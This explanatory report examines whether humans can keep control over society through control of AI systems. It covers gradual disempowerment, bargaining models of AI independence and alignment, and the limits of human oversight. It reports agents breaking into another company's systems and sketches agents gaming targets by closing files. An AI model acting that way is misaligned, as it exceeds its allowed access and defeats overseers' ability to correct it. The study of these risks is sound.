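# Can humans keep control over AI by controlling the machines themselves?

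## What does it mean to control society through its machines?

Control over the machines here means people's power to set what artificial intelligence (AI) systems do, to correct them and to stop them. It is separate from power over the councils, companies and armies that use them. An AI system, broadly, is a machine that learns from data how to produce predictions, text, decisions or actions. Who controls these systems matters more as they take over work that people used to do for one another, such as assessing claims, granting loans or drafting rules. People who stop doing that work lose the say in society that came with it, and instructing the machines may become their main way of influencing the result. Whether that would be enough depends on whether the machines follow instructions, whether anybody can tell if they do, and who gives the instructions.

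In a city benefits office that helps poor tenants with their rent, caseworkers read applications, ask for missing documents, make decisions, pay tenants and answer complaints. The city could replace these caseworkers with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools, such as a database or a payment system, to carry out tasks of many steps without a person approving each step. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, similarly defines an agent as a system that can plan and act on its own towards goals with the tools at its disposal. The panel considers agents a step change for governance because existing institutions developed around software with an identifiable person in the loop.

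Oversight means that people watch an AI system's behaviour or output, judge it, and intervene when it is wrong. For example, a supervisor might read a sample of the office's refusals every morning. The panel notes that nobody has yet turned oversight of agents into a measurable requirement. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what the people it serves want, but this definition doesn't specify who those people are. Agents that save money by refusing every doubtful claim may be well aligned with the finance director who operates them but badly aligned with the residents. The House of Lords Library, the research service of the UK Parliament's upper house, defines misalignment as AI behaving in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. In the benefits office, the director's intentions could easily conflict with the residents' values.

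### The argument in four steps

The following is a rough reconstruction, not a quotation, of the claim that control over society may come down to control over the machines.

1. People steer society through their work, their spending, their votes and the offices they hold.
2. AI systems can replace people in each of these roles.
3. Once they have, what people still steer is the AI.
4. So human control over society lasts only as long as human control over the machines.

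Step 1 is about ordinary influence. A caseworker who finds a rule cruel can apply it leniently, leak it to a newspaper or go on strike. A resident can vote the council out, or move away and take her spending and taxes with her. Neither runs the city, but each can make some policies harder to carry out. One objection is that people never controlled society and so cannot lose control of it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) attributes a version of this objection to Lee (2021). This doesn't undermine step 1, which is only about influence, but it is a useful warning against measuring the loss from an imaginary past in which ordinary people ran public institutions.

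"Replace" in step 2 means something different for each role. For work, it is literal. For spending, it means that agents choose and buy on people's behalf, or that less of the city's income reaches residents at all. For votes, it means that AI systems advise the voters, summarise the options for the councillors and carry out whatever the council decides; the argument does not need agents to cast ballots. The election still takes place, and it changes the agents' instructions. Step 2 is therefore most convincing for work and least convincing for votes. For all three roles, agents that can replace people will not necessarily do so, since a city could, for example, keep its caseworkers by law.

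Step 3 depends on a premise missing from the list, that people keep no other means of influence. Residents can still sue the city or protest in the square in front of the town hall, and both put pressure on the council without involving the agents. For step 3 to hold, such methods must lose their force once the city no longer needs the residents' labour or cooperation. Researchers call this process gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI gradually replaces them, without a revolt or a coup.

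The move from step 3 to step 4 is also open to a more basic doubt. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which doesn't mention power over any machine. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook and so stays hungry. On this view, tenants control their housing if they can reliably get housed, and a housing cooperative or a charity might house them even if nobody could control the city's agents. Chin and colleagues explicitly say that people might keep control of what they care about without direct control over AI. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it, as the tenants would if a payment system broke down often enough.

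The phrase "only as long as" in step 4 means that control over the machines is necessary, but it may not be sufficient. If one official writes the instructions, the agents might obey perfectly while the residents have no say. Chin and colleagues treat control as relative to who has it and at what level, so one group can be in control in a situation where another is not. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, expressed the worry behind step 4 at a conference in November 2026. According to the Hindustan Times, he asked, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" His "we" could mean eight billion people or the board of one company.

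### Setting, noticing, correcting, stopping

The word "control" also covers four different powers over the machine itself, and the city can have any one of them without the others.

Setting a goal is harder than it looks. The council tells the agents to decide every claim within ten days and to keep wrongful payments below 1 per cent of spending. The agents could meet both targets by quickly rejecting any claim with an unusual document in it, since a rejected claim involves no payment. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described an industrial example of this mistake in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). A bottle factory programmed to maximize productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The council also has to be able to reset goals, which Chin and colleagues count as part of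 control. When rents rise and the council changes the income limit, the agents have to work to the new limit.

Then somebody has to notice when the agents depart from what the council meant. Suppose the agents start closing the file of any applicant who doesn't answer an email within two days. The council's figures would look excellent, and the people with the most reason to complain would be those who seldom see their email. Wiener compared this lack of feedback to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient can't stand up because they send back no information about where the limbs are. He thought missing information could be as disabling as paralysis, because human action depends on feedback.

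Correcting the system means changing what the agents do while the office stays open. Officials must reopen the closed files, find and change what caused the closures, and check that the agents do not produce the same result in another way, such as by demanding a certificate that few tenants have. The system must also be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown.

Stopping the agents is the bluntest form of control. It may take one official a minute to cut off their access to the payment system. But if the last caseworker left three years ago, thousands of tenants will miss the rent on the first of the month. Control of the machines therefore isn't enough to make stopping the agents a useful option, because the city also needs people who still know how to do the caseworkers' job.

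One of these powers can fail while the others still work. A city with a working switch may not know when to use it. An inspector can publish a damning report on agents that nobody at the town hall can change. If the city rents its agents from a company, its technicians may be able to correct particular errors while the company sets the most important goals.

Chin and colleagues divide control differently. They ask for goals that people can set and reset; a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention; enough alignment between the goals of the parts; and requisite variety, a term from cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). Sensing is close to noticing, and intervention covers both correcting and stopping. Requisite variety means having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. It has no counterpart among the four powers, but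 it matters for all of them. If the agents make 6,000 decisions a day and a reviewer needs ten minutes to check one, five reviewers working eight hours can check 240, or 4 per cent. Their power to notice errors is therefore small compared with the number of decisions the agents make.

### What counts as losing control

In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), people have lost control of an autonomous AI system when they can't reliably steer it, limit what it does or halt it.

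A city does not have reliable control over its agents just because it managed to halt them last time. The panel likewise concluded that stopping the summer's incident was no assurance that people can reliably keep agents under control. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty about one as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

The panel's definition also does not require any harm. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, an earlier report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) for the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and the failure leads to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Under the panel's definition, the benefits office is out of control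 as soon as officials can no longer redirect the agents, even if every tenant is still receiving the right sum. RAND's definition would not apply until something went wrong. RAND's version makes sense for a report on emergency response, but the panel's suits the four-step argument better, because people can lose a power years before they need it. The weakness of the panel's definition is that its list leaves out noticing, and it is hard to see how anyone could reliably direct a system without it.

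Humans could lose control in more than one way. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, named three conditions in the press release: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. That describes what the House of Lords Library calls active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, either because somebody designed them to be hard to control or because they are misaligned. The Library contrasts this with pressures that lead organisations to automate more than they can properly oversee. The benefits office could easily lose control in this second way, without any agent resisting, if each year's budget cut one reviewer and each cut looked reasonable.

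All of these definitions are about control of the AI system. What happens to the tenants is a separate question. Chin and colleagues complain that writers on the subject often imply that losing control of AI leads to losing influence over the world, without showing how.

### From Butler to Good

The worry is much older than computers. Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has destroyed its advanced machines after a scholar wrote a treatise against them. The treatise is largely about how people could come to depend on machines without any machine rebelling. People feed, repair and improve machines because they benefit from it, until they cannot give the machines up without starving.

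Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took up Butler's theme in a 1951 talk but based his prediction on the machines' ability. He argued that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

In 1960, Wiener worried that machines could act too fast for people to control them, even if the machines were no cleverer than people. He granted that people may in principle eventually understand any machine they build, but this is no help if they understand it long after it has finished its task, just as a driver who reacts too slowly cannot avoid hitting a wall. As evidence, he cited a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that its purpose is the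 one they really desire. He also thought the wish for a perfect servant was contradictory, because a servant cannot be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. He supposed, for example, that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his less intelligent Roman master.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote a celebrated checkers program, replied in the same journal four months later. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* has an abridged version of his reply. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that was not put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" under rules the programmer specified.

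In his reply, Samuel concedes more than he seems to have wanted. Rejecting every odd document is a subsidiary intention in exactly his sense, because it follows from the council's targets even though no councillor intended it. His point also fits current systems less well, since their behaviour comes largely from what they learn from data, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes, and much less from written rules. Samuel is still useful on responsibility, because if the machine's purposes are somebody's purposes, it is fair to ask whose. Wiener illustrated the control problem with the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to fetching water and cannot make it stop. A later critic remarks in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* that this story is told from the designer's point of view, and it leaves out the people who merely live with the broom.

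*Comments by Arthur L. Samuel* (Samuel, 1981) discusses an earlier, more hopeful paper by Wiener, from around 1952. In it, Wiener expected that the age of the machine could be a great flourishing of human culture if people accepted "the primacy of man over his means of production", which is a condition on how society arranges its affairs. By 1960 his emphasis had moved to the machine and the purpose that people put into it.

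In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, stated the condition that later writers repeat most often. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, it could design still better ones. It would be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The machine would therefore have to supply the instructions for its own control as well as obey them. In the benefits office, the agents would have to design their own inspection, and someone at the town hall would have to be able to judge whether the design was good.

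## Why might control over the machines be the last control people have?

Step 3 of the argument, that people will be left with control over only the AI, holds only if strikes, lawsuits, protests and votes lose their force when nobody needs the people behind them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues at length that they would. It asks what keeps economies, states and cultures serving people fairly well, as they currently do, with some terrible exceptions.

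People influence institutions partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, boycotting companies, going on strike and choosing where to work. But institutions also need people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this matters more. The city with the benefits office needs caseworkers who turn up on Monday and are willing to do what it asks, and it needs residents who earn enough to pay taxes. Nobody designed this need as a safeguard, but it gives the city a reason to keep its residents healthy, educated and reasonably content. In this report, the implicit alignment of institutions means the tendency of economies, states and cultures to serve people because they need people's work and participation. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

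### The economy, the state and culture

People can usually buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to be paid, and customers have money from their own jobs. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70 per cent of US GDP and note that the share of GDP paid for labour has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. These figures overlap because they measure spending and income in the same economy, and most households can spend because somebody in them works. If AI does the work, the money goes by default to whoever owns the AI.

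Deliberate forms of influence then weaken too. A strike has little effect on an employer who can replace the strikers with machines, and a boycott has little effect when the boycotters have little to spend.

Firms would have strong reasons to make the change even if no manager wanted this result. A person needs years of training, while a company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing. Employers also pay social contributions on wages and follow safety rules written for people, and few such obligations apply to machines. Expectations could also speed up the change. If students think AI will soon do most translation, fewer will train as translators, and customers will then need the AI more.

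Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than now, while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford basics such as land and energy because AI-run businesses can pay more for them. Relative disempowerment would be easy to miss because GDP would be growing quickly. A falling labour share needn't make households poor, since Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that they could own shares in AI companies or receive payments from the government. But people would then depend on property law or the state's goodwill, so the state's own reasons for serving them would matter a great deal.

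States have needed their citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and run the administration. Drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped push rulers towards public education and wider political rights. Their main example of what happens when this need weakens is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and so depends less on taxes. Such states tend to be more independent of their citizens. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't test the full claim, because an oil state still needs people as clerks, police officers and soldiers.

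The soldiers may be the most important of these. A government that orders troops to fire on a crowd has to consider whether they will refuse, and whether they have relatives in the crowd. Automated forces would remove that worry. On a smaller scale, many officials use their own judgement when they apply the law to people. The caseworker can apply a cruel rule leniently, but the agents that replace her may simply apply it as written.

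Elections could continue, though Kulveit and colleagues suggest that politicians might come to rely on AI systems even to tell them what the existing law is. The deeper problem is that a government may no longer need people's cooperation to ignore an election result. Today, it would need officials to keep working, taxpayers to keep paying and police to keep obeying. If it needs none of these people, the constitution may still forbid it to ignore the result, but will be much easier to break.

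The argument about culture relies on an analogy with evolution. Ideas and practices have so far needed people to copy them. Useful ones, such as recipes or ways of settling disputes, spread partly because they helped the communities that had them, and very destructive ones tended to die out with the people who held them. AI systems that write, select and pass on material could weaken this limit on destructive ideas. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an erratic and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies, though the harm was small.

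Culture seems the weakest of the three cases. The old limit on culture allowed genocidal ideologies, so it isn't clear how much protection people would lose. Culture also shapes what people want, as the paper says, so it is hard to tell whether a culture has drifted away from human preferences or the preferences themselves have changed.

### How one loss leads to another

States regulate markets and public opinion restrains states, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence works just as well in the other direction. They cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

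Even a well-meant fix can move the problem somewhere else. Suppose AI has replaced most workers in the city, and the government taxes AI companies' profits and sends every resident enough money each month to cover the rent. The tenants are housed, perhaps better than before, but the government no longer depends on residents for its funding. Residents have therefore lost leverage, meaning what people can withhold from AI systems or their owners, or the costs they can impose on them. The government has also gained leverage over residents, because it can threaten to stop the payments.

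People could gradually lose control without any machine disobeying them. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sketches how this might happen. The first firms and politicians to adopt AI do well, and their rivals copy them. Later, a company board tries to overrule its AI's strategy, and the share price falls because the AI's strategy was better. Officials find that they don't understand a public service well enough to change it. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely any of this is, and one reason it gives for doubt is that advanced AI might help people solve the problem.

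Kulveit and colleagues show the direction of the pressures, but not how much dependence on people is enough to protect them or what could replace that dependence. Even a crude model helps answer those questions.

### Bargaining with a stronger party

The preprint *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) tests the hope that people and AI will keep needing each other and that both will therefore gain. Biologists use "mutualism" for a relationship between species that benefits both. In the preprint's model, the human population and the population of AI systems divide one unit of resources. The AI systems only have to behave as if they pursue goals that can differ from what people want, and the model includes no claim about what goes on inside them.

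People do well in the model if they end up at least as well off as they were before AI. They can do this with only part of the resources, because AI makes resources more productive. If AI makes the resources people hold 5 times as productive, people need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as before.

Whether an AI system with no concern for people would leave them a share of the resources depends on its independence, the fraction of its output that it could still produce without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. Suppose a system's capability is 10, meaning that it produces 10 units of whatever its goal is when it has all the resources and full human help. If its independence is 0.5, it produces 5 units alone. If it leaves people a 0.2 share of the resources and they keep working, it produces 8, so it gains from the deal. If its independence is 0.9, it produces 9 units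 alone and still only 8 with the deal, so it has no reason to accept.

The break-even point is an independence of 0.8. People can get their share through exchange only if that share is smaller than 1 minus the AI's independence. This assumes that keeping human work going doesn't take a larger share than 0.2. The AI's capability makes no difference. At a capability of 100 and an independence of 0.9, the AI would get 90 units without people and keep 80 under the deal, so the deal fails by the same proportion as at any other capability. A very powerful system that couldn't run without people might still have reason to treat them well, even when a much weaker system that could run without them would not.

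People have a second kind of leverage, because they may be able to reduce the AI's output if bargaining fails, for example by cutting its power or destroying its equipment. In Mohseni's model the two kinds add up, so at an independence of 0.9 people would need to threaten a loss of more than 0.1 of what the AI could produce with all the resources and full human help. At full independence they would need to threaten more than 0.2. Capability does matter here, because destroying 5 units of output removes half of the total at a capability of 10 but only a twentieth at 100. A threat that works well against an early system may therefore have little effect on a later one, even if people are still just as able to carry it out. A peace that rests on threats alone isn't mutualism, because the AI would do better if there were no people.

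All of this only shows when a good deal is possible. Whether people get one depends on bargaining power. Bargaining guarantees them only what they would have if the talks broke down, which may be less than they had before AI. Suppose a breakdown would cut people's welfare to half its former level, because the AI would outbid them for land and energy, and suppose a share of 0.05 is enough to keep them working. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power can then hold people at half of their former welfare, even if it depends on them completely. Both sides would accept this deal without any use of force.

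An AI's bargaining power can end a good arrangement for people long before the AI becomes independent. Mohseni computes an illustrative path on which AI makes resources in human hands 3 times as productive and its bargaining power grows along with everything else. People fall below their old standard when the AI's independence reaches about 0.34, roughly half the level at which a good deal becomes impossible. Across 16,384 combinations of settings, a deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62 per cent and came about without any alignment in 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, and he warns that they are not probabilities.

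### When only alignment is left

If an AI is fully independent of people and they have no useful threats against it, any resources it leaves to them are a loss to it unless it cares about them. Their protection then comes from the AI's alignment with people in general. The model represents this alignment as a number between 0 and 1, the weight that the AI's behaviour gives to human welfare relative to its own goal. Control over the machines matters so much here because people would use it to set that number and correct it if it came out wrong.

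The minimum follows from one comparison. Leaving people a share of 0.2 costs a system with capability 10 two units of its goal. It raises human welfare from 0 to the old standard, which is about 0.63 in the model's formula. With equal weights of 0.5, the system gives up 1 unit to gain 0.32, so it won't do it. The gain outweighs the loss only when alignment is above 0.76. The calculation is 2 ÷ (2 + 0.63), or in general:

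minimum alignment = (capability × share people need) ÷ (capability × share people need + old standard of welfare)

| Capability of the AI | Productivity of resources in human hands, compared with before AI | Share people need | Lower bound on alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 times | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 5 times | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 5 times | 0.2 | 0.997 |
| 100 | 50 times | 0.02 | 0.76 |

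The first three rows show why a small defect in alignment could become more serious as systems improve. A system with an alignment of 0.9 is above the bound at a capability of 10 but below it at 100, even though its values are the same. In the last row, human productivity has grown in step with the AI's capability, so people need only a tenth as much and the bound doesn't change. These are lower bounds, and if the AI has all the bargaining power, the model's exact requirement is about 0.84 in the first row and 0.98 in the second.

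These numbers are not suitable targets for engineers, because human welfare and the AI's output have no natural common unit. If we count the AI's output in units ten times as large, a capability of 10 becomes a capability of 1, and the bound drops from 0.76 to 0.24, though neither the AI nor the people have changed. But for any fixed choice of units, the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows, provided that extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI compared with their value to people. Mohseni calls this condition the premise of insatiable goals.

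The model also assumes, rather than proves, that human leverage will fall because more capable systems become more independent and human threats shrink relative to what the AI can produce. Mohseni argues that these assumptions are plausible because AI might come to do all the work that people do and robots might take over the supply chain for computing. He also cites the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides*, which lost its mitochondrion, a part that nearly all complex cells depend on, after it acquired another way to do an essential job that the mitochondrion had done. But dependence can last a long time when no substitute emerges, and whether a substitute for people will emerge is an empirical question.

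If people's leverage does fall, they have a reason to act before it is gone, and they could do so by halting the development of more independent systems. In the model, they halt whenever the later bargain would leave them worse off than the present one, even if both sides could have gained by continuing, because an AI that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep the present terms. Moderate alignment doesn't necessarily solve this. In one computed example, people halted despite possible gains for both sides in 65 per cent of the later situations when the AI had no alignment, and in 86 per cent when its alignment was 0.8. The better-aligned system had given them a better deal at the start, so they had more to lose by continuing.

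When AI systems compete and those that keep more resources spread faster, alignment lasts only while monitors reliably catch and penalise the misaligned ones. People have leverage only if nobody can undercut them, which is a problem for most workers. Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent human disempowerment, though this is disputed.

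### Would AI still need people?

The best-known economic argument that people's work would keep its value is comparative advantage. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that most people could still have well-paid work. Suppose a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces only $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 by running an AI electrical engineer, using it to see a patient would give up $1,000. It makes more sense to let the AI do the engineering and the human see the patient.

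The argument correctly shows that people can still add something, but not that they add enough to keep their position. In Smith's example, the engineer and the doctor together produce $2,200, of which the doctor's part is about 9 per cent. Put roughly into Mohseni's terms, the AI is 0.91 independent, and exchange can keep people at their old standard only if they need less than 9 per cent of the resources. AI would have to make resources in their hands more than 11 times as productive. That could happen, though the law of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee it. Smith expects a society made very rich by AI to pay its doctors far more than it does now.

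When Smith reposted the essay two years later, he complained that readers had taken him to be promising good jobs, when he had said only that they were possible if some limit applied to AI and not to people. Computing power is such a limit, since people don't run on chips. But people do need energy, and if the owners of AI can turn more of it into more AI, they may bid up its price until other people can't afford fuel or food. Something like this happened to horses, which were still good at pulling things when cars appeared but lost the competition for city land and human attention. Smith therefore favours some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres use, and he thinks most governments would step in before people starved.

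He may well be right about governments, but they would be stepping in for people whose work and taxes they might no longer need. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to become less responsive to people in that situation. If comparative advantage helps people only when they have political influence, it can't settle whether they will keep that influence.

Another reason to expect AI to keep depending on people is that new kinds of jobs keep appearing. Nobody worked in digital media marketing in 1950, for example. Smith points out that centuries of automation have widened the range of work people do, and that the median American earned about 50 per cent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's 2018 work on automation centres on new tasks. Mohseni cites them and concedes that if new tasks for people keep appearing, the AI's dependence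 on people need not end.

Past machines took over narrow jobs, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into work that the machines couldn't do. A calculator can do a sum, for example, but somebody has to decide which sums are worth doing. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over that judgement as well. If AI systems can learn a new job about as quickly as an employer can create it, new jobs will do little for people. The history of wages is weak evidence either way, because looms and tractors couldn't do the new jobs that followed them.

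In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo models the case in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. In the model, wages end up tied to the cost of the computing power that could reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of GDP goes to zero. This doesn't require wages to fall. If workers earned 60 units in an economy of 100 and still earned 60 when it had grown to 6,000, their share would have dropped from 60 per cent to 1 per cent.

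Restrepo also finds that a good deal of work might stay with people indefinitely. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks much of today's work may not matter enough to future growth for anyone to use computing power to replace it. But people could all have jobs and still have no leverage over the owners of AI, who wouldn't need their work. If hairdressers in a largely automated economy went on strike, for example, their customers would be inconvenienced, but the data centres would keep running.

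Employment figures and surveys of how many firms use AI are imperfect evidence of how much leverage people have lost. A firm may use AI in every department and still have to stop when its staff walk out, while another may keep a full payroll of people it hardly needs. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of what AI systems need, including labour, chips and power, still requires people. Kulveit and colleagues would add AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. The most familiar measure, labour's share of GDP, was still near its usual 60 per cent when they wrote in 2025. The collapse they fear was a forecast, and if it has begun, measures like these should have changed.

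### Would AI take what people have?

Even if AI stops needing people, it might leave them alone. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AI agents legal rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, so that systems with their own goals can pursue them openly by trading. In the comments on the post, Barnett argues that as people matter less to the economy, AI systems can harm them more easily but gain less by doing so. Most of us never think about hunter-gatherers, because they aren't in our way, but we would think about them a lot if they ran the major governments.

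A less comforting comparison is with wild animals, which people kill mostly by accident when they clear forests. Barnett replied that people, unlike animals, can negotiate and trade, and may be able to enhance their own abilities. He added that today's AI systems would have a reason to support norms that protect the weak, because newer systems will eventually surpass them. A critic in the same discussion objected that a peaceful settlement with a much stronger party can amount to extortion. Barnett thought that even then, people would probably be no worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI makes the economy so much larger. He admitted that he hadn't fully defended this point.

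In Mohseni's model, people can end up with less than they had before AI even while the economy booms, so a defence can't rest on growth alone and has to address how the total is divided. Barnett's own example also depends on leverage over the AI. He imagines a system with roughly human abilities that wants only to make paperclips and obeys the law because breaking it would risk deactivation. That threat might do little to deter a far more capable system, and somebody would have to enforce the law against it. If the enforcer is another AI system, people depend on that system's alignment.

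Barnett's argument is stronger if AI goals are satiable, meaning that a system eventually has enough. Mohseni agrees with what he takes to be Barnett's point, that an AI with a bounded goal has little reason to harm people who only want to consume. He also agrees that people are no worse off if an AI can get everything it wants without touching their land, energy or materials. When Mohseni reran his calculations so that the value of the AI's goal no longer grew with its capability, no combination of settings required an alignment of 0.9 or more. In the cases where people were weakest, the typical required alignment fell from 0.98 to 0.51.

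A lot therefore depends on what goals AI systems will pursue. An agent whose only goal is to clear the benefits office's inbox by Friday has little use for a second power station. But the company that rents out the agent may still want one, since competing companies rarely stop trying to earn more.

Even if an AI's goals are satiable, people may still need it to be partly aligned with them, because they may want to be able to correct it and not only to live comfortably beside it. Mohseni models this by letting people value control as well as consumption. Suppose the AI has nearly all the bargaining power and is achieving its bounded goal in full, and people give control half the weight in their welfare. If people with full control would correct the system half of the time, they can be better off than before AI only if alignment is at least 0.5. If they would correct it every time, alignment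 must be at least 0.67. The requirement no longer grows with the AI's capability, but it does grow with how well oversight works, because a system loses more by accepting effective oversight and so needs a stronger reason to accept it.

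## How well do people supervise automated systems today?

People can correct an AI system only after someone notices that it went wrong. The reviewers in the city's benefits office know the rent rules and can tell a sound refusal from a bad one when they look closely. Judging work beyond one's own ability is harder, but supervisors often miss errors even in work they understand well, and they did so long before AI agents existed.

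### The irony of automation

Researchers on human oversight still cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises its main irony: as an automated system becomes more capable, its operators lose skill and awareness of what is going on, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most.

A caseworker who decides thirty claims a day learns which odd-looking payslips are genuine. Once AI agents decide the claims and she only watches, she gets less practice, and the few claims that still need her are likely to be the odd ones. She may manage for years on what she already knows, but a successor who has never decided a claim won't have that knowledge.

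The evidence that skills decay in this way is suggestive. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies as a sign that people can lose expertise even in safety-critical work. But the study was observational, so something other than the AI may have affected the doctors' performance. Mitchell and colleagues also cite brain recordings of people who wrote essays with AI, though supervising a machine is different from writing with one.

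Even operators who keep their skills have trouble paying attention. People are bad at watching passively for long periods, as Gaube and colleagues point out, and a reliable system leaves them little else to do. They may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column in The Straits Times, mentions drivers who followed their GPS into rivers and students who followed robots away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency. It also describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road.

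Anyone can see that a car is about to hit something without special knowledge. But a driver has seconds to react, while an official reviewing a refusal has minutes. The Volvo result is therefore better evidence about people who expect a machine to handle the situation than about people whose job is to read carefully.

### Ten harmful actions in ten thousand

Suppose the agents in a larger city take 10,000 actions a day, from requesting a payslip to closing a file, and a person needs three minutes to check one. Checking them all takes 500 hours, or a full day's work for 63 people. If 10 of the actions are harmful, a reviewer who checks 160 a day sees a harmful one about once every six working days, and would be right 99.9 per cent of the time by approving everything unread.

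Suppose good reviewers catch 80 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flag only 5 per cent of the harmless ones. They flag 8 of the 10 harmful actions and miss 2, but they also flag about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Fewer than 2 per cent of their roughly 508 alarms are real.

Somebody then has to check the alarms. If a second team is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it cuts the list to about 31 alarms, of which 6 are real. But it also dismisses one or two real alarms, so almost four of the ten harmful actions now get through. In practice the second team might do worse, because its members would soon learn that nearly every alarm they receive is false.

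The first team could also flag fewer actions. For half of its alarms to be real, it would have to flag only about one in 1,250 harmless actions. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers collect cues until they have enough evidence to intervene. An overseer who demands more evidence raises fewer false alarms but also misses more harm. Clearer cues can reduce both kinds of mistake.

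The rates in this example are made up, but when harm is this rare, false alarms far outnumber real ones even if the false alarm rate is low. Improving the agents makes this problem worse in one respect, because reviewers then have even fewer real errors to find.

### When the machine is confidently wrong

The assumption that reviewers catch 80 per cent of harmful actions may also be too high. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments at the Wharton School on what people do when an AI system gives them a wrong answer. The 1,372 participants worked on puzzles in which a wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

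In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles in a laboratory. Shaw and Nave gave 238 of them a chatbot, which they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. These participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time.

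People without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people who had it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer as their own with hardly any scrutiny. The 79.8 per cent figure probably overstates the chatbot's effect, because people chose when to consult it, presumably when they were unsure, and some of them would have reached the same tempting answer alone. The drop from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent, which is large for a tool that people were free to ignore, is a better measure because Shaw and Nave decided at random who got the chatbot.

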